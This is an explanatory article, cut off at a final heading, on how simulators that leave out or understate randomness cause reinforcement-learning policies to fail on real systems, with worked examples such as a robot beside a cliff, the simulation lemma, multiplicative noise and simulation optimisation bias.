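# Understated noise in simulators and the reinforcement-learning policies that fail because of it

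## Simulators, policies and the kinds of randomness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most agents train in a simulator, a computer model of the task, because training can take millions of trials and no real robot or patient could withstand that many errors. These simulators often respond to an action the same way every time, or at least more regularly than the real system does. Real wheels slip on wet floors, gusts push drones sideways, and two patients react differently to the same dose. A simulator that omits these effects or makes them too small understates the noise, so the agent learns to act in a world more predictable than the real one. The behaviour it learns may then score only slightly lower than expected in the real world, or it may be the wrong behaviour.

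### States, actions and the transition kernel

Researchers usually write such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) set out the standard form in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. At each time step, the agent in state s takes an action a, earns a reward and moves to a next state s'. A probability distribution determines the starting state of each episode (a single run of the task). The transition kernel, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The kernel is deterministic if each state and action lead to one next state with probability 1.

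A small grid illustrates all this. It has three squares in a row, A, B and C, with walls all round. A robot starts in A and has to reach C, where the episode ends. It can try to move left or right, and each attempt earns a reward of −1. On a dry floor, P(B | A, right) = 1 and P(C | B, right) = 1. On a wet floor, the wheels slide sideways one time in five, and the robot bumps the wall and stays put. Then P(B | A, right) = 0.8 and P(A | A, right) = 0.2, and the probabilities from B change in the same way. This is called a slip, in which the environment carries out a movement other than the one the agent chose, with some probability p at each step, here 0.2.

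A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. "Always go right" is a policy. Its expected return is the average, over everything random, of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dewanto and Gallagher trace its use to a practical difficulty, which is that the plain sum of rewards over an endless run may be infinite. The corridor run ends, so γ can be 1. With that value, "always go right" has a return of −2 on the dry floor. On the wet floor each square takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the expected return drops to −2.5. No other policy does better on either floor. Leaving out the noise therefore overstates the expected return here but doesn't change which policy is best, so missing noise doesn't always lead to a worse policy.

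An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores what the agent observes, whereas a closed-loop policy reacts to observations. "Right, right, stop" is open-loop. On the dry floor it earns −2, the same as the closed-loop rule, so no number of dry runs would reveal the difference between them. On the wet floor it reaches C with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and otherwise the robot halts short of the goal. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the same problem in a popular test suite of Atari 2600 games. The suite's console emulator always starts in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome, so a high score does not show whether a policy is robust and closed-loop or just a memorised sequence.

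### Why train in a simulator, and why a deterministic one

A simulator is a second kernel, P_sim, that stands in for the real one, P_real. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list the bottlenecks in collecting data on real machines: hardware costs money, people have to be present, and much of the work is hard to automate. Simulated robots run faster than real time, thousands at once on graphics processors, and can't injure anyone when they fall. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, needs a great many trials, so most of its training is done in simulation, usually a deterministic one, according to Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

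A noisy simulator can still give reproducible results, because its noise comes from a random-number generator, and the same seed (the generator's starting value) reproduces the same noise. Reproducibility is therefore a rather weak reason to make a simulator deterministic, though it is a common one, and repeatable experiments are among the advantages Aljalbout and colleagues name.

Speed is a better reason to leave noise out of a simulator. If the kernel is deterministic, one sample of each state and action is enough to learn it, a property that one of the algorithms in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* relies on. With noise, the designer has to average over many samples. In the wet corridor, the return has a variance of 0.625, so estimating the expected return with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 250 episodes, compared with one on the dry floor.

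Simulators can also average out physical variation. An engineer typically gives a floor a single friction value, although the real floor has patches, dust and puddles. In the corridor, the averaged model would move the robot 0.8 of a square at every attempt, which is correct on average but leaves out the event that causes the trouble. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators typically ignore random disturbances entirely or represent them as simplified Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve), which misses how real disturbances are correlated across space and time.

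Sometimes a simulator understates noise because nobody has written the code for it yet. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of practice tasks, includes Taxi, in which a cab fetches and delivers a passenger on a grid. Taxi comes from a paper by T. G. Dietterich that had random transitions, but older Gymnasium documentation describes the task as not stochastic and lists Dietterich's probabilities as a to-do item. Gymnasium added the missing options in June 2025, according to its release notes. With rain on, the cab moves as intended 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. A "fickle" passenger has a 30% chance of changing destination once the cab has moved one square. Both options are off by default, and the rain did not behave as documented until a fix in April 2026. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task in the same library, the optional wind did not change randomly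 at each reset until October 2024. Episodes were therefore not statistically independent, and anyone who had switched the wind on got less variety than they thought. These are toy tasks and small bugs, but they show that a noise setting needs checking like any other code.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real system, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. For the policy "always go right", trained dry and deployed wet, it is 0.5. Terminology varies in the field, and Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. For the dynamics, they define that mismatch as the average of D(P_sim ‖ P_real) over the states and actions that occur in the real system, where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are.

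They leave the choice of D open, and the choice matters a good deal when the simulator leaves out noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The corridor's mismatch is ln(1/0.8), about 0.22, with the simulator first, but infinite with the real floor first, because the dry simulator gives probability zero to an event that happens one time in five.

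Neither quantity measures how good a policy is. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimising the performance gap. Taken literally, this is too weak, because a robot that always drives left never leaves A on either floor, scores equally badly on both, and so has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues also observe, more usefully, that transfer does not require an exact copy of the world, since a policy can be robust to the differences that remain.

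Missing noise is also only one source of the gap. Simulated joints are stiff while real ones flex, simulated contacts are cruder than real ones, and simulators rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load, which reduces motor torque. Better predictions fix these errors, but they can't fix a missing slip, because a single predicted next state can't represent both slipping and not slipping when both occur.

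### Five things that pass for randomness

People say "the environment is random" and mean quite different things. The model in Zhao and colleagues helps to sort them out. In slightly simplified notation, one step of a control system looks like this:

- o = f(s) + ε_o, what the agent measures
- u = g(a) + ε_u, what the motors do with the chosen action
- s' = h(s, u) + ε_s, where the system ends up

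The three ε terms take new random values at every step. The functions f, g and h contain parameters such as mass, friction or the type of camera, which stay fixed during an episode. In the usual deterministic simulator, every ε is zero and the parameters never change.

Transition noise is randomness in the next state once the state and action are fixed. Zhao and colleagues give changing wind as the example for ε_s. Whether an effect counts as noise depends on what the state includes. Aljalbout and colleagues describe turbulence as chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until even a perfect model cannot reproduce the motion. For a drone whose state contains its position and speed but nothing about the air, turbulence is transition noise even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

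Action noise, ε_u, enters between the decision and the movement, for instance inside a motor. Summing over the movements that might result gives P(s' | s, a) = Σ_u Pr(u | a) · P(s' | s, u), so action noise ends up inside the transition kernel, and from the agent's position it is one source of transition noise among others. It has a restriction of its own, though. If the environment merely swaps one legal action for another, the system can only land where some legal action would have taken it, while a gust can carry a drone to places no command reaches. (With sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previously executed action, the state has to include that action for the Markov property to hold.)

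Observation noise can occur even when the world itself is deterministic. If a robot is in B but its sensor reports C, a policy that stops at C will stop the robot too early. The formal model becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to act on a belief about the state. Variation between logged runs doesn't prove transition noise. Ten runs of the same closed-loop policy can end differently on a deterministic floor because different sensor errors led to different actions.

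Variation in parameters between episodes is the kind of randomness most easily mistaken for noise in the transitions. Suppose a dose lowers some blood value by 1 unit in half of all patients and by 3 units in the other half, and each patient responds identically every time. The simulator picks a patient at random when the episode starts. Every transition after that is deterministic, however many patients the simulator includes, and after ten doses the value has fallen by either 10 or 30. If the response were instead drawn independently at each dose, the odds for the first dose would be the same, but the total fall after ten doses would average 20 with a standard deviation of about 3. An agent with a memory can also work out from the first response which kind of patient it has, but if responses were independent, the first would not help it predict the next.

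A random starting state has the same limitation. Atari experiments often begin each episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions before the agent takes over. This changes where the agent starts, but the emulator is still deterministic from there on, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. In the game Freeway, the method has no effect at all. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of earlier experiments, the basic benchmarks of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, randomise only the starting state.

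The remaining kind is the designer's ignorance of the true kernel, which is not a property of the world. The slip rate on a particular warehouse floor is a single number, perhaps 0.1 or 0.3, that the designer has not measured. A thousand test drives would estimate it closely, but they would not reduce the transition noise, so the robot would slip as often as before. Designers often handle an unknown value by drawing it at random for each training episode (domain randomisation). The resulting code looks just like code for a fleet of robots on many different floors, which is probably where much of the confusion starts.

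### Cliff Walking and FrozenLake

Two toy worlds appear often in this field, partly because a reader can check their transition probabilities by hand. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* and *Frozen Lake* give their current rules.

| | Cliff Walking | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 rows by 12 columns | 4 by 4 in the standard map; also 8 by 8 |
| Start and goal | Bottom left, bottom right | Top left, bottom right |
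| Hazard | Ten cliff squares along the bottom row, between start and goal | Four holes in the standard map |
| Reward | −1 per step, −100 for a step into the cliff | +1 at the goal, otherwise 0 |
| After a fall | Back to the start; the episode goes on | The episode ends |
| Slipping | Off by default | On by default |

The rewards make the two worlds less alike than they look. Cliff Walking penalizes every step, so a detour lowers the return. FrozenLake has no penalty for time as long as the player reaches the goal within 100 steps (200 on the larger map). Without discounting, its expected return is the probability of reaching the goal within that limit.

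In FrozenLake, a player on slippery ice moves in the intended direction with a probability that Gymnasium calls the success rate, and the two perpendicular directions split the remaining probability equally. The default rate is 1/3, so p = 2/3 and most moves go in a perpendicular direction. A player who chooses left moves left, up or down with probability 1/3 each, and never right. The rate has been adjustable since September 2025. At a rate of 3/4, each perpendicular direction has probability 1/8.

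Cliff Walking has had a slippery option since October 2024. Gymnasium's page for it mentions perpendicular moves but gives no probabilities, and it still includes the old remark that the transition probability is always 1. The probabilities are easy to find elsewhere. EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the documentation of another library that offers the same task, describes a uniform draw from the intended direction and its two perpendiculars. StFX's *Cliff Walking*, a university course assignment, includes a lightly modified copy of the code that also gives each direction a probability of one third.

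In that code, the kernel is a table with one entry per state and action. For the sixth square from the left in the row just above the cliff and the action "right", the entry has one line when slipping is off: the player moves one square right with probability 1 and reward −1. With slipping on, the entry has three lines, each with probability 1/3: the player moves right for −1, moves up for −1, or falls off the cliff for −100 and starts again from the bottom-left corner.

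## How a small chance of slipping changes the best policy

In the wet corridor, "always go right" was the best policy no matter how often the wheels slipped. If the corridor runs beside a cliff, even a surprisingly low slip rate makes a different policy better.

### The edge and the detour

A robot has to get from one end of a cliff to the other. The edge route takes 10 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, and at each step the robot slips over the edge with probability p, which gives a further −100 and ends the episode. A detour behind a wall takes 14 steps with the same reward per step and no risk of a fall, so its undiscounted return is −14 whatever p is. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) adds a similar slip to a 6-by-6 version of Cliff Walking, where the agent sometimes moves one square towards the cliff instead of making its intended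 move. The paper only evaluates a policy that moves at random, so it does not address the choice of route.

The robot completes the edge route with probability q = (1 − p)^10. It takes the first step for certain, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and these ten terms add up to (1 − q)/p steps on average. It falls with probability 1 − q. The expected return is therefore

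J(edge) = −(1 − q)/p − 100(1 − q) = −(1 − q)(1/p + 100)

At p = 0 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is −10, as it should be.

| Slip rate p | Chance of getting across by the edge | Return of the edge | Return of the detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −10 | −14 | Edge |
| 0.002 | 98.0% | −11.9 | −14 | Edge |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | −19.1 | −14 | Detour |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | −48.2 | −14 | Detour |
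| 0.1 | 34.9% | −71.6 | −14 | Detour |

The two routes tie when p is about 0.0043, or one slip in roughly 234 steps. For small p, each increase of 0.001 reduces the edge route's four-step lead by a little under one step, so the lead is gone soon after 0.004. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000 instead of 100, the routes would tie at about 0.0004.

Slips this rare are easy to miss. At p = 0.01, nine crossings in ten return −10, which is better than the detour ever does, and the tenth ends in a fall and returns between −101 and −110. Someone who watches five real crossings has a 60% chance of seeing no fall. Estimating p therefore takes much more data than a demonstration provides.

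If the designer adds noise to the simulator but sets p to only 0.002, the robot falls in about one in fifty training crossings, and the edge still scores better, at −11.9 against −14. On a real floor with p = 0.01, this robot takes the edge and averages −19.1, the same as a robot trained with no noise. The added noise made the predicted score slightly more accurate but did not change the behaviour. A robot trained with p = 0.006 would take the right route even on a real floor with p = 0.1. The simulated score for the edge is −15.6, far from the true −71.6, but the error does no harm because both slip rates are above 0.0043.

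### What it costs to ignore the noise

The reality gap doesn't capture this kind of mistake. A better measure is the true return of the truly best policy minus the true return of the policy that is best in the simulator:

cost of ignoring noise = J_real(π*_real) − J_real(π*_sim)

Both terms are returns in the real system, so the loss from ignoring noise is never negative and doesn't depend on the simulator's scores. At p = 0.01, a robot trained without noise loses −14 − (−19.1) = 5.1. It loses 34.2 at p = 0.05 and 57.6 at p = 0.1. Its reality gap at p = 0.01 is 9.1, which is larger than its loss because the simulator predicted a return of −10. In the wet corridor, the gap was 0.5 and the loss was zero.

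Stochastic programming, the branch of operations research that optimises decisions under random data, has a closely related quantity called the value of the stochastic solution. Birge, in *The value of the stochastic solution* (1982), describes it as the potential benefit of solving the random problem instead of a deterministic one that replaces the random parameters with their expected values. Whether using expected values is safer than dropping the noise depends on what the modeller averages. If a slip moves the robot one square sideways with probability 0.01, the average motion is a drift of 0.01 squares per step. That adds up to a tenth of a square over the whole route, so the robot never falls in the averaged model and the planner picks the edge. If the modeller averages the costs instead, each edge step costs 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, the route costs 20, and the planner picks the detour.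 A physics simulator with one average friction value does the first kind of averaging.

Too much noise in the simulator also hurts performance. A robot trained at p = 0.01 takes the detour, and on a real floor with p = 0.002 it loses 2.1 by doing so. In this example, the loss from an overestimate is at most 4, while the loss from an underestimate can reach about 88, which makes planning for the worst plausible p appealing. This asymmetry depends on the numbers chosen here. With a detour of 100 steps, the loss from an overestimate could reach 90, and the loss from an underestimate would be at most about 2.

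### How wrong can a simulated value be?

Evaluating two routes is easy, but a realistic task has far too many policies to evaluate them all. Theorists therefore look for a guarantee that depends only on how far apart the two kernels are. The standard one is the simulation lemma, which first appeared in work on efficient exploration, according to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

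Total-variation distance measures the mismatch as the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any single event. The distance between a dry floor and one with a 1% chance of slipping is 0.01. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite whichever floor's transition probabilities come first.

Suppose the distance is at most ε for every state and action, and every reward lies between 0 and Rmax. Fix one policy, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s in the real system and V̂(s) the same thing in the simulator. Neither can exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), the sum of the largest possible rewards. Each value equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

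- V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P_real(s') V(s')
- V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P_sim(s') V̂(s')

(P_real and P_sim here mean the probabilities of s' under the policy's action in s.) Subtracting the second line from the first, and splitting the difference in two, gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P_real(s') [V(s') − V̂(s')] + γ Σ [P_real(s') − P_sim(s')] V̂(s')

Call the largest error over all states Δ. The first sum is an average of later errors, so it is at most Δ. The second sum is the error from a single step. It moves at most ε of probability between states whose values differ by at most Rmax/(1 − γ), so it is at most εRmax/(1 − γ). Hence Δ ≤ γΔ + γεRmax/(1 − γ), and rearranging gives

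Δ ≤ γεRmax / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and a 1% slip, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, while the largest possible return is 100. So even if a simulator is right about 99% of what happens at each step, the bound guarantees almost nothing about a policy's value.

Some of this is slack in the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, the recursion charges a fresh ε at every step, even for runs that have already gone astray, and eventually it has misplaced more than the whole of the probability. They keep track of the probability that the two systems still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)^t. With the rewards known exactly, the bound becomes

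Δ ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ) − Rmax/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is about 49.7 for the same numbers. (Lobel and Parr define their ε as twice the total-variation distance, so their formula has ε/2 in it.)

The bound can't be tightened without more information, because a two-state example attains it exactly. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the good state. In the simulator it stays there forever, and its return is 100. In the real system it has a 1% chance per step of dropping into a state that gives no reward and has no exit, and its return is 50.3. Discounting at 0.99 already works like a 1% chance per step that the rewards end. Because the agent can't recover from a slip, the slip roughly doubles that chance and so roughly halves the return.

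Lobel and Parr also show that the loss from ignoring noise is at most twice the value error. The truly best policy can outperform the one that scores best in simulation only if the simulator misvalues at least one of them. With the tight bound on value error, the loss could still be as high as 99.5 out of 100, so this result also guarantees almost nothing. In the cliff example, the simulator overrates the edge route by 9.1 and values the detour correctly. The edge route scores 4 higher in simulation, so choosing it loses 9.1 − 4 = 5.1 in reality. If the simulator had overrated both routes by 9.1, the detour would have scored higher in simulation too.

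An exact version of the lemma better explains why some slips matter more than others. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the value error as the sum of single-step errors along the runs the policy actually makes, with later errors discounted. Each single-step error is the misplaced probability weighted by the simulated values of the states involved. In the wet corridor, a slip puts the robot one step behind, so the error per attempt is 0.2 × 1, and an average of 2.5 attempts gives 0.5. Beside the cliff with p = 0.01, the error per step is between 0.91 and 1, because a fall is 91 to 100 worse than carrying on, and these errors add up to an average of 9.1 over the steps the robot survives to take. The value error is therefore 18 times larger beside the cliff than in the corridor, although the slip rate is a twentieth as high.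 The distance between two kernels is a poor guide to the value error on its own, and a designer also has to know where the policy goes and what a slip does there.

The same paper cites Lobel and Parr for the view that the bound's dependence on error and horizon is tight, so progress has to come from how one learns the simulator, not from sharper analysis. The bound is tight in the limit of small errors, where the classic version is the best linear approximation. At a 1% slip and γ = 0.99, the classic bound is already twice as large as it needs to be, though even half that value is too large to be reassuring.

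### When the noise makes no difference

There is an important class of problems in which leaving out the noise costs nothing. Let x be the distance of some machine from where it should be, u the control the agent applies, and w a random push with mean zero and variance s². The next position is

x' = ax + bu + w

and the agent wants to minimise the average of x'². Since w is independent of everything else,

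E[x'²] = (ax + bu)² + s²

The agent can't influence s², so the best action is u = −ax/b with or without the push, which only makes the result worse by a fixed amount. The same argument works over many steps. If the future cost is a constant times x² plus another constant, the noise adds only a constant to it, and the cost one step earlier has the same form. This remains true with a quadratic penalty on control effort.

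In some problems the best control does not depend on the noise level, a property control theorists call certainty equivalence. It requires linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and additive noise, meaning noise whose size does not depend on the state or the action. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen (2005) works out a continuous-time example in which a drifting particle incurs a cost of αx²/2 at the final time t_f and a quadratic cost, with weight R, for steering. The best control is −αx/(R + α(t_f − t)). The noise level appears in the expected cost but not in the control, which Kappen calls a general property of linear-quadratic problems.

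Something like this probably explains why noise-free simulators work well for tasks such as holding a drone level in light gusts, where the motion is close to linear and small errors matter little. But the conditions fail in ordinary situations. A motor stops responding linearly when it reaches its maximum force. A steady wind has a nonzero mean, which changes the best action. The penalty near a cliff is far from quadratic, since a push that stops just short of the edge incurs no penalty and a slightly larger one incurs a penalty of 100.

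Certainty equivalence also concerns the closed-loop rule, "observe x, then apply −ax/b". This rule can be among the best policies in a noise-free simulator, but an open-loop policy that takes the same actions without observing x scores just as well there, as on the dry floor of the corridor.

### When the response to an action is random

Suppose the randomness is in what the control does:

x' = ax + (b + η)u

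where η has mean zero and variance σ² and takes a new value at every step. A worn brake might behave this way, gripping harder on some presses than on others. The dynamics are linear on average and the cost is still quadratic, but now

E[x'²] = (ax + bu)² + σ²u²

The noise term grows with the action, so the agent can reduce it by doing less. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

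u = −abx / (b² + σ²)

in place of −ax/b. With a = b = 1, x = 10 and σ = 0.5, the best action shrinks from −10 to −8. The noise-free simulator predicts that −10 removes the error completely. In reality it leaves an average squared error of 25, whereas −8 leaves 20, so ignoring the noise costs 5. If σ is as large as b, the best action is half the simulator's.

This is a special case of a formula in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2019). The general formula covers any number of states and controls and also allows noise that multiplies the state. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) also notes that the best control depends explicitly on the uncertainty when the noise is multiplicative but not when it is additive, and that the multiplicative version is far less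 widely known. This may be part of the trouble, because an engineer who has learned that noise doesn't matter in linear-quadratic control has learned a result about additive noise.

Over many steps, ignoring the noise can make the error grow, which is worse than correcting it inefficiently. Suppose a = 1.5, so that the error grows by half at each step if left alone, with b = 1, σ = 0.8 and no penalty on control effort. In the simulator, the noise-free rule u = −1.5x scores perfectly because it brings the error to zero in a single step. In the real system, it multiplies the average squared error by 1.5² × 0.8² = 1.44 at every step, so that average grows without limit. The cautious rule u = −0.915x multiplies it by 0.88, so the error dies away. If η follows a bell curve, the error also shrinks in most individual runs under the noise-free rule, but it becomes so large in a few runs that the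 average still grows. A handful of trials would therefore look fine, as in the cliff example.

Gravell and colleagues call a system mean-square stable if the average squared state goes to zero. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it is easy to find systems that lose this property under a standard controller designed without accounting for multiplicative noise. For some systems, even extra caution is not enough, because no linear rule of this kind can stabilise them once the variance is large enough.

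### Routes that switch as the noise grows

In the brake example, the best force decreases smoothly as noise increases, whereas in the cliff example the best policy jumps from one route to another. Kappen studied such jumps using a drunken spider that wants to get home, either over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The spider sways randomly left and right, and the variance of the sway grows by ν per unit of time.

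The bridge is 0.2 wide and takes 4 units of time to cross. At ν = 0.001, a spider that didn't correct its course would stray by about 0.06 during the crossing (one standard deviation), so it would mostly stay on. The best policy is then the same as without noise, and a spider that starts level with the lake should take the bridge. At ν = 0.1, it would stray by about 0.63, three times the bridge's full width. Kappen's estimates, from 1,000 simulated runs per starting point, come almost entirely from paths round the lake, because a spider that tries the bridge almost always drowns. The best starting position also moves back from the shore, because the spider can fall in from the bank too. Kappen ran only these two noise levels, so the experiment doesn't show how much noise it takes for the route round the lake to become better than the bridge.

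A simpler problem does have an exact threshold. A particle flies at constant speed towards a wall with two slits, at +1 and −1, and can steer sideways while noise pushes it about. With time T left before the wall, the best steering at sideways position x is

u = (tanh(x/νT) − x) / T

Close to the middle, tanh(x/νT) is about x/νT, so u is about x(1/νT − 1)/T. This points back to the middle if νT is greater than 1, and outwards to the nearer slit if νT is less than 1. The best policy is therefore to wait in the middle until T falls to 1/ν before choosing a slit. Until then, noise may still carry the particle to the other slit, which would waste any early effort. Without noise there is no reason to wait. For a particle at x = 0.5 with T = 2 and ν = 1, the noise-free rule steers in the wrong direction, outwards at 0.25 instead of inwards at about 0.13.

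In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen argues that such critical noise levels should be common in stochastic control. His proof covers only systems where the control enters the dynamics linearly, has a quadratic cost, and is penalized lightly in exactly the directions where the noise is strong. He expects the result to hold more widely but does not prove it. The cliff example gives some support for this, since it lies outside that class and still has a threshold.

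Both routes have the same expected return at the threshold, so a small error in p near there lowers the return only slightly, even if it changes the robot's route. A robot trained at p = 0.004 takes the edge route, and on a floor with p = 0.005 it loses only 0.7 in return. Losses are large when p is well below the threshold in the simulator and well above it in the real system.

### Q-learning, SARSA and accidental noise

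An agent trained in a deterministic world sometimes learns to stay away from the edge anyway, because its own behaviour during training is random. The classic demonstration uses Cliff Walking with no slipping and two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Both usually take the action with the highest estimate but explore with a random action 10% of the time. After each step they move Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

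- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s', ·), where the maximum runs over all actions in the next state
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s', a'), where a' is the action the agent really takes next

The Q-learning target assumes the best possible action from the next state on, so the estimates describe a policy that never explores. Q-learning learns the shortest path, 13 steps along the edge, and falls off during training whenever a random action is "down". SARSA's estimates include the effects of random actions, so it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, makes the same point with a robot near the top of a staircase. Passing close to the stairs may be the best policy for a robot that never explores but dangerous for one that does.

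With four actions and 10% exploration, "down" comes up at random on 2.5% of steps. For the SARSA agent this is much like a slip with p = 0.025, well above the 0.0043 at which the detour becomes the better path in the example above. Exploration therefore substitutes for the noise missing from the simulator, but nobody has matched its rate to the slipperiness of the real floor. With an exploration rate below about 1.7%, the chance of a random "down" would drop under 0.0043 and SARSA would learn the edge path again. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, as is common, SARSA too ends up on the edge. On a floor that is actually dry, the longer path wastes steps once exploration stops.

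Q-learning can still account for noise in the simulator. Its targets leave out the agent's own random actions, but they are computed from the state where the agent actually landed. If the simulator includes slips, some of those landings are falls, so Q-learning also learns to avoid the edge.

In Gymnasium's slippery Cliff Walking, the best first move is left, into the wall. Choosing "up" from the start sends the agent right, over the cliff, one time in three. If the agent chooses "left" instead, it stays put two times in three and moves up the third time, so it leaves the start safely after three steps on average. Without slipping, an agent that chooses "left" at the start never leaves it.

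## How training exploits a simulator that always responds the same way

On a dry floor, the path along the edge of a cliff is the best one, and a competent learning algorithm will find it. Training can also produce much odder policies. It tries thousands or millions of candidates and keeps whichever scores highest, so a policy that works only because of a quirk of the simulator can beat one that would work anywhere. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that nothing stops the learner from exploiting the simulator in this way, and they cite agents that gained an unexpected advantage from a physics engine.

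The winning policy's score can be too high for two reasons. The simulator may respond more regularly than the real system does, which makes the score wrong however many runs it averages. Or the score may average too few random runs, so that part of the policy's lead is luck, which more runs would remove. In both cases, the policy does well in simulation and worse elsewhere.

### Policies that need the same response every time

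If the same action in the same state always has the same effect, a policy can succeed in the simulator without abilities it would need on the real system. It can count steps instead of sensing its position, and it can pass a hazard with no margin. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, an agent can exploit bugs in the Atari game Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. The sequence works every time in a deterministic emulator, but it would often fail if the timing varied by a frame or two.

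In a simulator where nothing goes wrong, a policy earns no reward for recovering from errors, so training does not favor closed-loop policies over open-loop ones. An open-loop policy may even be simpler, so the search may find it sooner.

### Picking the luckiest policy

Selecting the policy with the highest score inflates the winner's score even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose a hundred policies all have a true expected return of 50, and the score from a single run is normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the hundred scores will average about 75. If each policy's score is instead the average of a hundred runs, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the highest score averages about 52.5.

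Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this inflation the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator that draws its parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, at random. Let J(θ) be the expected return of the policy with parameters θ over all possible draws, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average return over n particular draws. The bias is

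b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum runs over all policies. To see why it can't be negative, take the truly best policy, θ*. In any batch of n draws, the highest score is at least as high as the score of θ*. Averaged over many batches, the score of θ* is J(θ*), so the average highest score can't be less than that. The bias is zero only if θ* comes top, or ties for top, in every batch.

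Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected bias never grows as n increases. Leaving out each of n + 1 draws in turn gives n + 1 batches of n draws, and a policy's average score over all the draws equals the average of its scores on these batches. The highest score any single policy can get on the whole set therefore can't exceed the average of the highest scores on the batches, since a different policy can be chosen for each batch. The argument doesn't depend on what the simulator draws, so it also applies to random slips during a run.

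In one illustration, a person in a catapult is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to set the spring for the lowest possible flight on average. If the person picks the setting that works best for 30 randomly drawn planets, the simulated flight is, on average, about 0.91 metres lower than even the best overall setting can achieve. This difference is the bias. The gap between the simulated and actual flights is somewhat larger, because the chosen setting is usually not quite the best one.

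Running the simulator more times doesn't correct the error from leaving out slipping. If slipping would cut the return of those hundred policies from 50 to 30, a million runs without slipping would only estimate the 50 more precisely. In a fully deterministic simulator with one starting state, the selection bias is zero, but the score can still be badly wrong.

Muratore and colleagues blur this distinction a little. They introduce the bias as a matter of exploiting a simulator's modelling errors, but their formula compares a sample only with the distribution it came from. To estimate the bias, they have to assume that the randomised simulator could have drawn the real system, which they acknowledge nobody can guarantee for a real machine. If none of the draws contains a slip, the estimated bias can shrink to zero even though the real robot still falls off the cliff.

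Experiments by Muratore and colleagues include a failure that more runs would not have prevented. They trained policies to balance a ball on a tilting plate and a pole on a moving cart, using one fixed set of physical parameters plus observation noise. The policies solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole, whereas policies trained on randomised parameters mostly succeeded. Muratore and colleagues suggest a wrong friction value as one explanation for the ball. That would be an error in a parameter rather than missing transition noise, but it too would have been the same in every simulated run.

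A noisy simulator can have some of the weaknesses of a deterministic one if the designer fixes its random seeds. According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, Ng and Jordan proposed fixing the seeds in 2000 so that every policy would face the same random events, which makes comparisons between policies fairer. But if there are only a few seeds, training can find a policy that suits the particular gusts and slips those seeds produce. Testing the winning policy on new seeds exposes this problem.

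The same precaution applies to published scores. Atari researchers often test an agent at intervals during training and report the best result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* calls this score a statistically biased estimate of the agent's best performance and recommends a second, independent evaluation. That corrects the reported score but doesn't find a better policy if the chosen one won by luck.

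### Thirty evolved robots

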